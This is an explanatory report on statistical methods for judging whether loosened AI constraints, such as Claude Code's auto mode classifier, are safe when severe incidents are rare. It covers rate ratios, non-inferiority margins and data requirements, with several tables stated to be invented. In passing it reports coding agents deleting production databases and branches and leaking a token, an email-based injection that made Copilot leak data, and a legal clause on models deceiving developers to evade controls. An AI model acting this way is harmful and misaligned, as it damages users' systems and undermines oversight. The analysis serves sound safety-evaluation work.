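# Checking whether looser AI constraints are safe when serious incidents are rare

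## Loosened AI constraints and the record of incidents that follows

Companies that build or run AI systems restrict what those systems may do. For example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's behalf, asks before it deletes a file. A constraint is any such rule, refusal, filter, approval step or access limit, and a relaxation is a deliberate change that removes or weakens one. An incident is an event in which the system caused or contributed to harm above a stated severity. Companies can check whether a relaxation was safe by watching whether incidents become more frequent after it. This works well for small, common harms, but for rare and severe ones it takes a long time, and the company may have to decide what to do next before it has an answer.

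### What companies loosen, and why

Developers build some constraints into a model by training it to refuse certain requests. Other constraints are outside the model, such as content filters that check its inputs or outputs, approval prompts that require a person to confirm an action, and limits on tools and network access that make some actions impossible.

All of these constraints get in the way of legitimate work. A model that refuses questions about poisons blocks toxicologists as well as poisoners, because it usually cannot tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the GPT-5 models, gives this as a reason for moving away from flat refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its answer instead of sorting requests into allowed and forbidden, so a question about a virus can get a general reply without the detail an attacker would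 need. Limits on access also obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run in a sandbox, an isolated space where its tools can do little damage. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, explains that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

One problem with approval prompts is that people stop reading them. In that post Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of prompts; Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates are weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too (Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands). The steps users take to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. According to the 2026 post,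 62% had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. A constraint that looks strict in the documentation may be much looser in use, which matters later for any before-and-after comparison.

### Three relaxations

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. Until then, the agent by default asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, sorts proposed actions into safe and dangerous and decides whether to approve them. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,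 the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

Anthropic gave approval fatigue and productivity as its reasons for the change. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic also argued that the change made users safer, citing a comparison of harm in flagged sessions and a study with paid testers, among other evidence. Auto mode removes a human approval step, and Anthropic had earlier called the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who read the prompts carefully. For someone who had turned the prompts off, auto mode is more restrictive. The same product change can therefore raise permissiveness (how much a configuration lets the system do without refusal, block or human approval)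 for some users and lower it for others.

The relevant harm is damage to data and computer systems. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes cases where an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live production database. An outcome check would have to detect similar events among paying customers, whose files and servers Anthropic does not manage.

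The second case concerns ChatGPT and mental health. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He wrote that OpenAI had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax the restrictions. The Independent's *ChatGPT to reduce mental health safeguards and let users make erotica* reports that he promised a version within weeks that could act like a friend if the user wanted one, and erotica for verified adults in December. The newspaper said it was unclear exactly which restrictions Altman meant to reduce.

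OpenAI released a more conversational model on 12 November. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) does not present the release as fulfilling Altman's promise, and describes the safeguards as largely unchanged. On deliberately difficult test conversations, both new models did slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI did not release the erotica in the period these accounts cover. It delayed the "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats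 and emotional attachment before making a product decision. Checking the outcome of the October statement therefore first requires establishing which part of it took effect, and when.

The harm here is psychological: delusions that a chatbot reinforces, mania, dependence, self-harm, and suicide. It happens outside the product, so OpenAI can see the conversation but rarely what happened afterward. A coroner or doctor who sees the outcome may never learn about the conversation.

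The third case is the least clear. OpenAI grades its models for dangerous capabilities, and in biology and chemistry a "High" grade means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High and switched on the matching safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. The summary gives no reason for the new rating. The closest it comes to an explanation is that executives told staff the models should not say "no" too often, so as not to block health researchers.

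According to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information, and refers credible threats to the police. The reply, as Pearl relays it, did not address the rating. OpenAI's own documents are also hard to reconcile with the reported downgrade. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry, as it had treated GPT-5 at launch. One possible explanation is that the ratings differed between versions, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls that model the first of the faster "Instant" line to count as High. The downgrade may have concerned one variant, or the Journal's sources may have meant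 something else by it. A lower rating would loosen constraints only if OpenAI removed some safeguard as a result, and neither The Decoder nor Pearl establishes that it did.

The harm to detect after loosening constraints would be a poisoning or biological attack that a chatbot had helped someone plan. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about such things, mostly poisons. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of the investigation. OpenAI suspended the accounts and did not notify the authorities, so the public record does not show what happened after the suspensions.

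### The check in its simplest form

One can compare the incident rate before the relaxation with the rate after it. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for an incident, measured in sessions, actions, users or time. For example, if a service has 12 incidents in 3 million sessions before a change and 20 in 4 million after it, the count rises by two thirds, but the rate rises only from 4 to 5 per million sessions. The rate ratio is the second rate divided by the first, here 1.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no change in the rate.

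A ratio of 1.25 is hard to interpret because counts go up and down by chance. The running example is a hypothetical coding-agent service that handles 10 million sessions a month and has three tiers of incidents. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Tier | Example | Rate | Expected count | Expected count if the risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An afternoon's unsaved work lost | 1 per 10,000 sessions | 1,000 a month | 2,000 a month |
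| Serious | A firm's production database destroyed | 1 per 10 million sessions | 1 a month | 2 a month |
| Extreme | Lasting damage across many organisations | 1 per billion sessions | 1 in about 8 years | 1 in about 4 years |

"One a month" is an average. Some months will bring no serious incident and some will bring three, with nothing about the service having changed. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If λ is the average number per period, the probability of seeing exactly k events is

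P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k−1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. For serious incidents at the invented service, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Serious incidents in a month | Average of 1 | Average of 2 (risk doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 6% | 18% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 14% |

The columns overlap heavily. A month with two serious incidents is ordinary at the old rate, and about one month in seven will have none even after the risk has doubled. Real incidents often cluster because a single flaw can cause many failures at once, which makes the counts vary more than the formula predicts.

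A confidence interval gives the range of averages that could plausibly have produced an observed count. Analysts build a 95% interval with a method that, over many uses, captures the true average at least 95% of the time. For a month with 1,000 minor incidents, the interval runs from about 939 to 1,064, which is narrow enough to act on. For a month with one serious incident, it runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true average could be a small fraction of what the company believed, or more than five times as high.

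Before launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI compared the new models with the old ones on live traffic, looking for bad responses to users in distress. Such responses are so rare, and the trials were so small, that OpenAI warned of "wide error bars". GPT-5.1 Instant appeared to do worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence, and OpenAI released it while continuing to measure. Counts of actual harm would have been even smaller, because only some of the bad responses would have led to harm.

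The check can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm means concluding that a relaxation raised the risk when it did not, which holds back a useful product for no reason. False reassurance means concluding that the risk has not risen when it has. Suppose the invented service raises an alarm in any month with three or more serious incidents. If the relaxation changed nothing, chance alone will trigger the alarm in 8% of months, or about once a year. If the relaxation doubled the risk, there will be no alarm in 68% of months.

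That 32% is the rule's statistical power, the probability that a test detects an increase of a stated size if the increase is real. If the company sounded the alarm at two incidents instead, power would rise to 59%, but the false alarm rate would rise to 26%. With only a month of data, no threshold keeps both false alarms and missed increases low, though the company can calculate how much more data it would need. The statement "we saw no significant increase" is close to worthless as a claim about safety unless the company also reports the test's power.

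Incident counts are also lagging indicators, which change only after harm has occurred. Leading indicators are meant to change before anyone gets hurt. Examples include the number of dangerous actions that a classifier blocks and the number of users who ask for a poison recipe. These events are far more common than incidents and can be counted immediately, but someone has to show that they track the harm. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but the same figure could come from an agent that often attempts dangerous actions or from a classifier that stops harmless ones. If it rose to 15% next month, nobody could tell from the number alone whether the service had become more dangerous or better defended.

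More serious incidents are rarer, so there are fewer of them to learn from. At the hypothetical service, a doubling of minor incidents would be obvious within a day or two, but a doubling of serious ones would probably not set off the three-incident alarm in any given month. Extreme incidents would matter most in deciding whether to loosen a constraint, but a year without one is weak evidence that the risk hasn't risen. The probability of such a year is 89% if the relaxation changed nothing and 79% if it doubled the risk. Even if the relaxation made extreme incidents ten times as likely, the company would still have a 30% chance of seeing none in the first year.

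## Defining the incident, the exposure and the largest acceptable increase

Before anyone looks at the data, the company has to decide what counts as an incident, which measure of exposure to divide the incident count by, and how large an increase it would accept. Each choice can change whether the company judges the looser constraints safe, so someone who chooses after seeing the counts can easily, even in good faith, pick the combination that gives the answer they wanted.

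### What counts as an incident

A severity scale sorts incidents by how much harm they did. Each level needs an anchor, a concrete example or threshold that lets two graders agree. Anthropic graded coding-agent sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Scales for AI in general have to cover greater harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on five levels. "Substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss above $100 billion.

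The numbers on a severity scale only rank incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to grade public incident reports, has five levels for each of 13 types of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) points out that MIT's labels don't make these levels evenly spaced, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Average severity is therefore a poor measure to track. It would also usually fall if looser constraints added a thousand trivial incidents and one catastrophe.

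The company also has to choose how severe an incident must be to count. A low threshold gives many more events, which makes the statistics easier, but it can hide a rise in serious incidents. At the invented coding-agent service, counting every incident gives about 1,001 a month, and counting only the serious ones gives 1. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a relaxation cuts minor incidents by 5% and triples the serious ones. The total falls from 1,001 to 953, so a company that counts everything together will conclude that the service has become safer. This could happen if a classifier that replaces human approval catches common small mistakes but misses unusual destructive ones.

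Public definitions of an incident vary widely in breadth. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, note that it includes allegations without determining whether each is true. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare this definition with narrower legal ones. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but it also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an AI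 system destroyed a production database, the event would belong in the AI Incident Database, might count as serious harm to property in the EU, and would almost certainly not count in California.

Some records mix harm that happened with harm that could have happened. An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database counts harm as "severe" if people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a death and a near miss can get the same grade. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, separates the two. It includes a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, and a demonstration, with no documented harm to any customer, that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. For an outcome check, demonstrations and near misses belong in a separate count, because their number depends heavily on how hard people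 look for them.

Public reports are also a bad guide to how common each severity level is, because few people report minor failures such as a lost scratch file. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) graded coding-agent failures that users had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and file bug reports, and placed nearly 60% of them toward the critical end of the scale.

The result can also depend on whether the company counts repeats of the same failure as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If a single faulty update wipes 40 customers' databases, the company should probably count one incident in the rate ratio, because 40 deletions with a shared cause provide little more evidence than one about how often such causes arise. It should still add up all 40 losses when it measures the harm.

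The other rule concerns harm that the user asked for. Anthropic graded how explicitly users had requested each harmful action, and compared its two modes, manual approval and auto mode, on harm that users had not explicitly requested. Under manual approval, the user has agreed to each action that triggered a prompt, but Anthropic evidently did not treat a click on "approve" as an explicit request. A grader who did would find much less unrequested harm under manual approval, and the comparison might then favor manual approval.

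### What to divide by

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that for most uses of AI the exposure is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a rise in reported harms comes from worse systems, better reporting or wider use. Self-driving cars are largely an exception, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. In medicine, an analyst could count every model output, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same number of harms would give very different rates depending on which one was counted.

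*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for setting the question in advance: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur in this period? For the invented service, the question might be how many customers who let the agent work on live systems lose a production database in a year because of its actions.

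Mengesha and colleagues tried the template on US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. All conversations of this kind rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell by almost half even though the number of harmful conversations grew.

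The totals for bad responses are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues based the share of bad responses on tests published by OpenAI. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says that it chose test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The downward trend is more believable, though it also rests mainly on one company's tests.

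A company with its own logs has the opposite difficulty, because it can choose among several denominators. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, its estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The choice of denominator matters when relaxing a constraint changes how much people use the system, as it often does. A friendlier chatbot may attract more messages from each user, and an agent that no longer stops for approval can work for longer in each session.

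The table uses invented figures to show how much this can matter. The hypothetical service had 12 serious incidents in a year under the tighter setting and 18 in a year under the looser one.

| Exposure | Tighter year | Looser year | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 120 million | 120 million | 1.5 |
| Users | 1 million | 1.2 million | 1.25 |
| Actions | 2.4 billion | 4.8 billion | 0.75 |

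All three ratios are correct. The risk per session rose by half while the risk per action fell by a quarter, because the average session now contains twice as many actions. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent makes worse decisions should look at the risk per action. That measure is misleading as a test of the relaxation, because the relaxation caused the extra actions and dividing by them removes part of its effect.

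The number of users is a better measure of exposure here, because a customer cares about the chance of losing a database over the year, regardless of how many steps the agent took to delete it. The company should still report the total number of incidents, which rose by half, because people whose records were in those databases may never have used the service.

Dividing serious incidents by useful work can hide a rise in harm from anyone who reads only the ratio. If each user of the invented service got 25% more done, in line with Anthropic's pull-request figure for auto mode, serious incidents per completed task would not have changed, even though there were more incidents. A defender of the relaxation could reasonably argue that the extra work justifies some added risk, but that benefit should be weighed against the harm separately.

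The denominator also limits what can be concluded from one of Anthropic's main safety figures. Among sessions that its safety pipeline flagged for review, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained unrequested harm at level 7 or above. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions (invented figures). The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. The flagging could equally have been skewed the other way. Without the number of flagged sessions and the total for each mode, the comparison does not establish which mode has more harm per session.

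### Why "no significant increase" is the wrong standard

The usual statistical test assumes that the relaxation changed nothing and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. This limits false alarms about the relaxation, but it doesn't reward collecting more data. A company that wants to find "no significant increase" can improve its chances by stopping early.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the new version is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance (*Suitability Filter*, 2025). Here, the margin is the largest rate ratio that the company would tolerate. The company calculates a confidence interval for the ratio and accepts the relaxation only if the upper end (the upper confidence limit) is below the margin. Medical regulators require the margin to be set in advance in trials of this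 type. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the test as a tool for showing that an AI system adds little risk.

Suppose the company had decided beforehand to count users and to tolerate at most a doubling of serious incidents, which is a margin of 2. With a incidents in one period and b in the other, an approximate 95% interval for the rate ratio RR runs from

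RR ÷ e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)) to RR × e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 12 and 18 incidents, the exponential comes to about 2.08. The ratio per user is 1.25, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6. (Exact methods give a somewhat wider interval for counts this small, but the verdicts stay the same.)

The interval includes 1, so the relaxation passes the ordinary test, and the company could truthfully announce that it found no significant increase in serious incidents. But the interval also extends past 2, so the relaxation fails the non-inferiority test. This failure does not mean that the risk doubled, since the data are consistent with anything from a 40% fall to a 160% rise. It means that the company does not yet have evidence that the relaxation is safe.

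If the company had not chosen the denominator in advance, someone could have made the relaxation pass by counting incidents per action instead of per session. The ratio per action is 0.75 and its upper limit is 1.6, which is under the margin, while the upper limit per session is 3.1, which is over it.

With plentiful data, the two tests can disagree in the other direction. Suppose minor incidents at the service rose from 12,000 in the tighter year to 15,600 in the looser one, or from 12 to 13 per thousand users. The interval for the ratio runs from 1.06 to 1.11. The increase is statistically significant, but it would pass comfortably if the company had set a margin of 1.25 for minor harm. A rule that rejects any statistically significant increase would block this relaxation because of a small rise in minor incidents, yet approve the one that might have more than doubled the number of destroyed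 databases.

A calculation in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It assumes that an update lowers a model's score by 0.20, that the developer would tolerate a drop of only 0.05, and that the measurement has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.10. A developer who releases the update unless the data show unacceptable harm will release it 56% of the time, while one who requires a non-inferiority result will release it less than 0.1% of the time.

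A relaxation that passes is still not proven safe. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes the result as a decision with a controlled error rate, and the error rate is controlled only if the method's assumptions hold. If the true ratio were exactly 2, the rule based on a 95% interval would wrongly accept the relaxation about 2.5% of the time. Requiring a low upper limit is also difficult, because tight margins need far more incidents than a company would ever want to see.

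### A three-point margin in practice

Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, applied such a margin to a constraint that operators can loosen by accident. Many language models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token (a word or part of one) through only a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. Operators can speed up these models by running fewer experts per token, but Potraghloo and colleagues found that this can weaken refusals while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. When a prompt told Qwen1.5-MoE not to refuse, running fewer experts raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 46.6% to 65.0%. Their remedy, SafeStart, runs the usual number of experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, and fewer after that.

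They then tested the remedy on 889 new requests. Before generating any answers, they decided that SafeStart would count as non-inferior to the original model if the upper end of a 90% interval for the increase in harmful answers was below 3 percentage points.

| Model | Increase with fewer experts | Increase with SafeStart | Verdict on SafeStart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Passed |
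| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | Passed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | Failed |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed because the interval around its best estimate extended beyond the margin of 3, even though the estimate itself was 2.6. All three models would have passed if the rule were read more loosely, as applying only to the best estimate.

The 3-point margin is less well supported. Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they first set it after two models had run, though they fixed the rule for the 889 requests in advance. They also found that rerunning an unmodified model with the prompts reordered could change the result by up to 2.75 points. A margin much below 3 would therefore have been hard to test, but that doesn't show whether three more harmful answers per hundred requests is tolerable. The margin also counts every harmful answer equally, whether it helps someone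 post fake reviews of a rival bar (one of the paper's examples) or do something lethal. The interval was also more lenient than the 95% interval that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires for its own non-inferiority tests.

A margin in percentage points suits common events. Adding three points to a rate of 46.6% increases it by about 6%. At the hypothetical service, three points would mean incidents in 300,000 more sessions every month. For rare harms, the margin has to be a ratio or a number of additional incidents.

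### Setting the margin from expected harm

Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood multiplied by impact. The same multiplication can produce a margin. If a service has N incidents a year at a given level, each causing an average loss of S, a rate ratio of m adds a yearly loss of

N × (m − 1) × S

assuming that exposure stays the same. The company decides how much added loss the benefits of the relaxation would justify, and solves for m.

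Suppose the relaxation at the invented service saves users time worth $60 million a year. The company might accept up to $18 million of added expected harm, with $6 million allowed for each tier. It sets this limit well below the estimated benefit because that estimate could be wrong. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Tier | Incidents a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year | Margin |
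|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 12,000 | $100 | $1.2 million | 6 |
| Serious | 12 | $500,000 | $6 million | 2 |
| Extreme | 0.12 | $1 billion | $120 million | 1.05 |

A doubling of minor incidents would cost $1.2 million, a small fraction of the benefit. A doubling of extreme incidents would cost $120 million in expectation, twice the benefit, even though the company would probably see none for years. The same ratio can therefore be tolerable in one tier and unacceptable in another, so a single margin would be wrong for almost every tier. The extreme tier's margin of 1.05 also can't be confirmed from any record of such rare incidents. A company that holds to that margin has to rely on other evidence, or keep the constraints that guard against extreme harm and loosen only the rest.

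These margins depend on uncertain loss estimates. The "substantial" level in the survey by Saeri and colleagues covers a hundredfold range, and estimates for events that have never happened are even less certain. If the extreme loss were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the margin would shrink to 1.005. The calculation also treats one $1 billion disaster as equal to ten million lost afternoons at $100 each, which many people would reject, especially if the disaster were irreversible. The margin of 6 for minor incidents is a maximum that few companies would want to approach, because customers would leave long before then.

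Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. If a chatbot may contribute to suicides, the company could state its margin as a number of additional events, so that it has to say openly how many it would accept. For serious incidents at the invented service, a margin of 2 means 12 more destroyed databases a year.

The developer that sets the margin has an incentive to set it high, because it earns revenue from a looser product while much of the loss falls on customers and on people who never agreed to the risk. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and government bodies the most responsibility for reducing them. If the developer publishes its margin before loosening the constraints, the people exposed to the risk at least have a chance to object.

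## Calculating how much data a rare event requires

Before loosening a constraint, the company can calculate how long it would have to collect incident data to tell whether the change is safe. The wait depends mainly on how many incidents occur. An estimate based on two incidents in a billion sessions is proportionally as uncertain as one based on two in a thousand, so when harm is rare, more harmless sessions add little to the estimate's relative precision. The calculations below assume that every incident is recorded promptly and that only the constraint changed. Both assumptions are optimistic, so the real waits are longer.

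### Clean records and the rule of three

The easiest case to analyse is a record with no incidents in it. Suppose each session has the same small probability p of a serious incident and that sessions are independent. The probability that n sessions in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record of that length would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

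Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 6,000 clean sessions, for example, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in N, it needs 3N clean sessions. The table applies this rule to the invented coding-agent service.

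| Tier | Old rate | Clean sessions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 per 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 hours |
| Serious | 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 3 months |
| Extreme | 1 per billion | 3 billion | 25 years |

These are the shortest possible waits, and the service would probably have to wait longer. If the relaxation changed nothing, the service would still average three incidents over the period in the last column, and it would have only a 5% chance of having none and passing the test. For an 80% chance of three months without a serious incident, the rate of serious incidents would have to fall to about a thirteenth of its old value.

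If an incident occurs during the wait, the test can continue but must run longer. The upper limit on the expected number of incidents is 3.0 after no incidents, 4.7 after one, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. So the company would need 4.7 months with only one serious incident, or 6.3 months with only two, to show that the rate was no more than one a month.

The wait is shorter if the company can tolerate some increase in incidents. If it can accept a doubling of serious incidents, it needs only a month and a half without a serious incident. For extreme incidents, it can accept a rise of only 5%, which shortens the wait from 25 years to just under 24.

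### Comparing two periods

Most services will have some incidents both before and after the company relaxes its constraints, so it has to compare two uncertain counts. Using the square roots of the counts makes it easier to calculate how much data the comparison requires. When a count follows the Poisson distribution, its standard deviation (the typical distance from its average) grows with the average, which makes comparisons awkward. But the standard deviation of its square root is close to 1/2 unless the average is tiny.

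Suppose the tighter and looser periods have equal exposure. The expected number of incidents is μ in the tighter period and R × μ in the looser one, where R is the true rate ratio. The calculation has three steps.

1. The difference between the two square roots has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71. Its average is √(Rμ) − √μ, which equals √μ × (√R − 1).
2. To keep false alarms at 5%, the company concludes that the rate rose only if the difference exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. (This is a one-sided test, because the company is looking only for an increase.)
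3. To have 80% power, the average difference has to be another 0.842 standard deviations above that threshold.

Setting the average difference equal to 1.645 + 0.842 standard deviations and solving for μ gives

μ = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (2 × (√R − 1)²) ≈ 3.09 / (√R − 1)²

For a doubling, √2 − 1 is 0.414, so μ is 18. For a 50% rise, μ is 61. The next table converts these counts into time at the invented service.

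| Rate ratio to detect | Expected incidents in the tighter period | Minor: time on each side | Serious: time on each side | Extreme: time on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 hours | 6 months | 48 years |
| 2 | 18 | half a day | 18 months | 150 years |
| 1.5 | 61 | 2 days | 5 years | 510 years |
| 1.25 | 222 | a week | 18 years | 1,850 years |
| 1.05 | 5,069 | 5 months | 420 years | 42,000 years |

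Small increases are much harder to detect than large ones. The number of incidents required more than triples when the increase halves from 100% to 50%, and nearly quadruples when it halves again to 25%. The bottom right cell corresponds to the company's margin for extreme incidents.

An exact test gives similar answers. If the relaxation had no effect and the exposures are equal, each incident is as likely to fall in one period as in the other, like a coin toss. With 54 incidents in total, the company would need at least 34 in the looser period to conclude that the rate had risen. A fair coin gives 34 or more heads in 54 tosses just under 4% of the time, and 33 or more about 7% of the time. With 18 expected incidents before the change and 36 after it, this test detects the doubling about 75% of the time. To reach 80% power, it needs about 20 expected incidents in the tighter period for a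 doubling, or about 65 for a 50% rise. The square-root formula is slightly optimistic, but not by enough to affect a decision.

If the company already knew the old rate exactly, only the new count would be uncertain, and the required number would halve to about 9 for a doubling and 31 for a 50% rise. An exact calculation gives a consistent result. At an old rate of one serious incident a month, the company would raise an alarm if it saw 15 or more in nine months. The chance of that is 4% if nothing had changed and 79% if the risk had doubled. A long record under the tighter setting provides part of this benefit. With three years of earlier data, the invented service would need 12 months of data after the relaxation.

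Showing that a relaxation is acceptable takes more data than detecting a doubling. If the margin is 2 and the risk hasn't changed, then by the same method the company needs 27 incidents on each side for an 80% chance of passing. It needs 34 if it uses the 95% interval from the previous section, which is stricter than a one-sided 5% test. With a year of data on each side, or about 12 serious incidents in each, a company would have only about a 40% chance of passing with a harmless relaxation.

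Detecting an increase in risk also requires letting the harm happen. If the relaxation doubled the risk, the company would expect 36 destroyed databases over the 18 months of looser operation, 18 of them due to the relaxation. At the invented average loss of $500,000, the relaxation would have cost customers $9 million by the end of the test. A service with ten times the traffic would have its answer in under two months, but after the same 36 losses. The company can stop earlier if the evidence is strong, but checking the data repeatedly raises the false alarm rate unless it uses a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

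### The miles needed to prove that a car is safe

Self-driving cars raised the same problem a decade before AI agents did. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show they were at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

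More ambitious claims take far more driving.

| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if there are no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20% below the human rate, with 50% power | 5 billion | 225 years |
| 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 518 years |
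| 5% below the human rate, with 80% power | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

The second row comes from a formula that any company can use. Estimating a rate to within a fraction δ with 95% confidence takes about (1.96/δ)² incidents, which is 96 when δ is 20%. The invented service would need eight years to record that many serious incidents, and 800 years to record that many extreme ones. Its "old rate" is therefore a rough estimate, and a calculation that treats it as known will be too optimistic.

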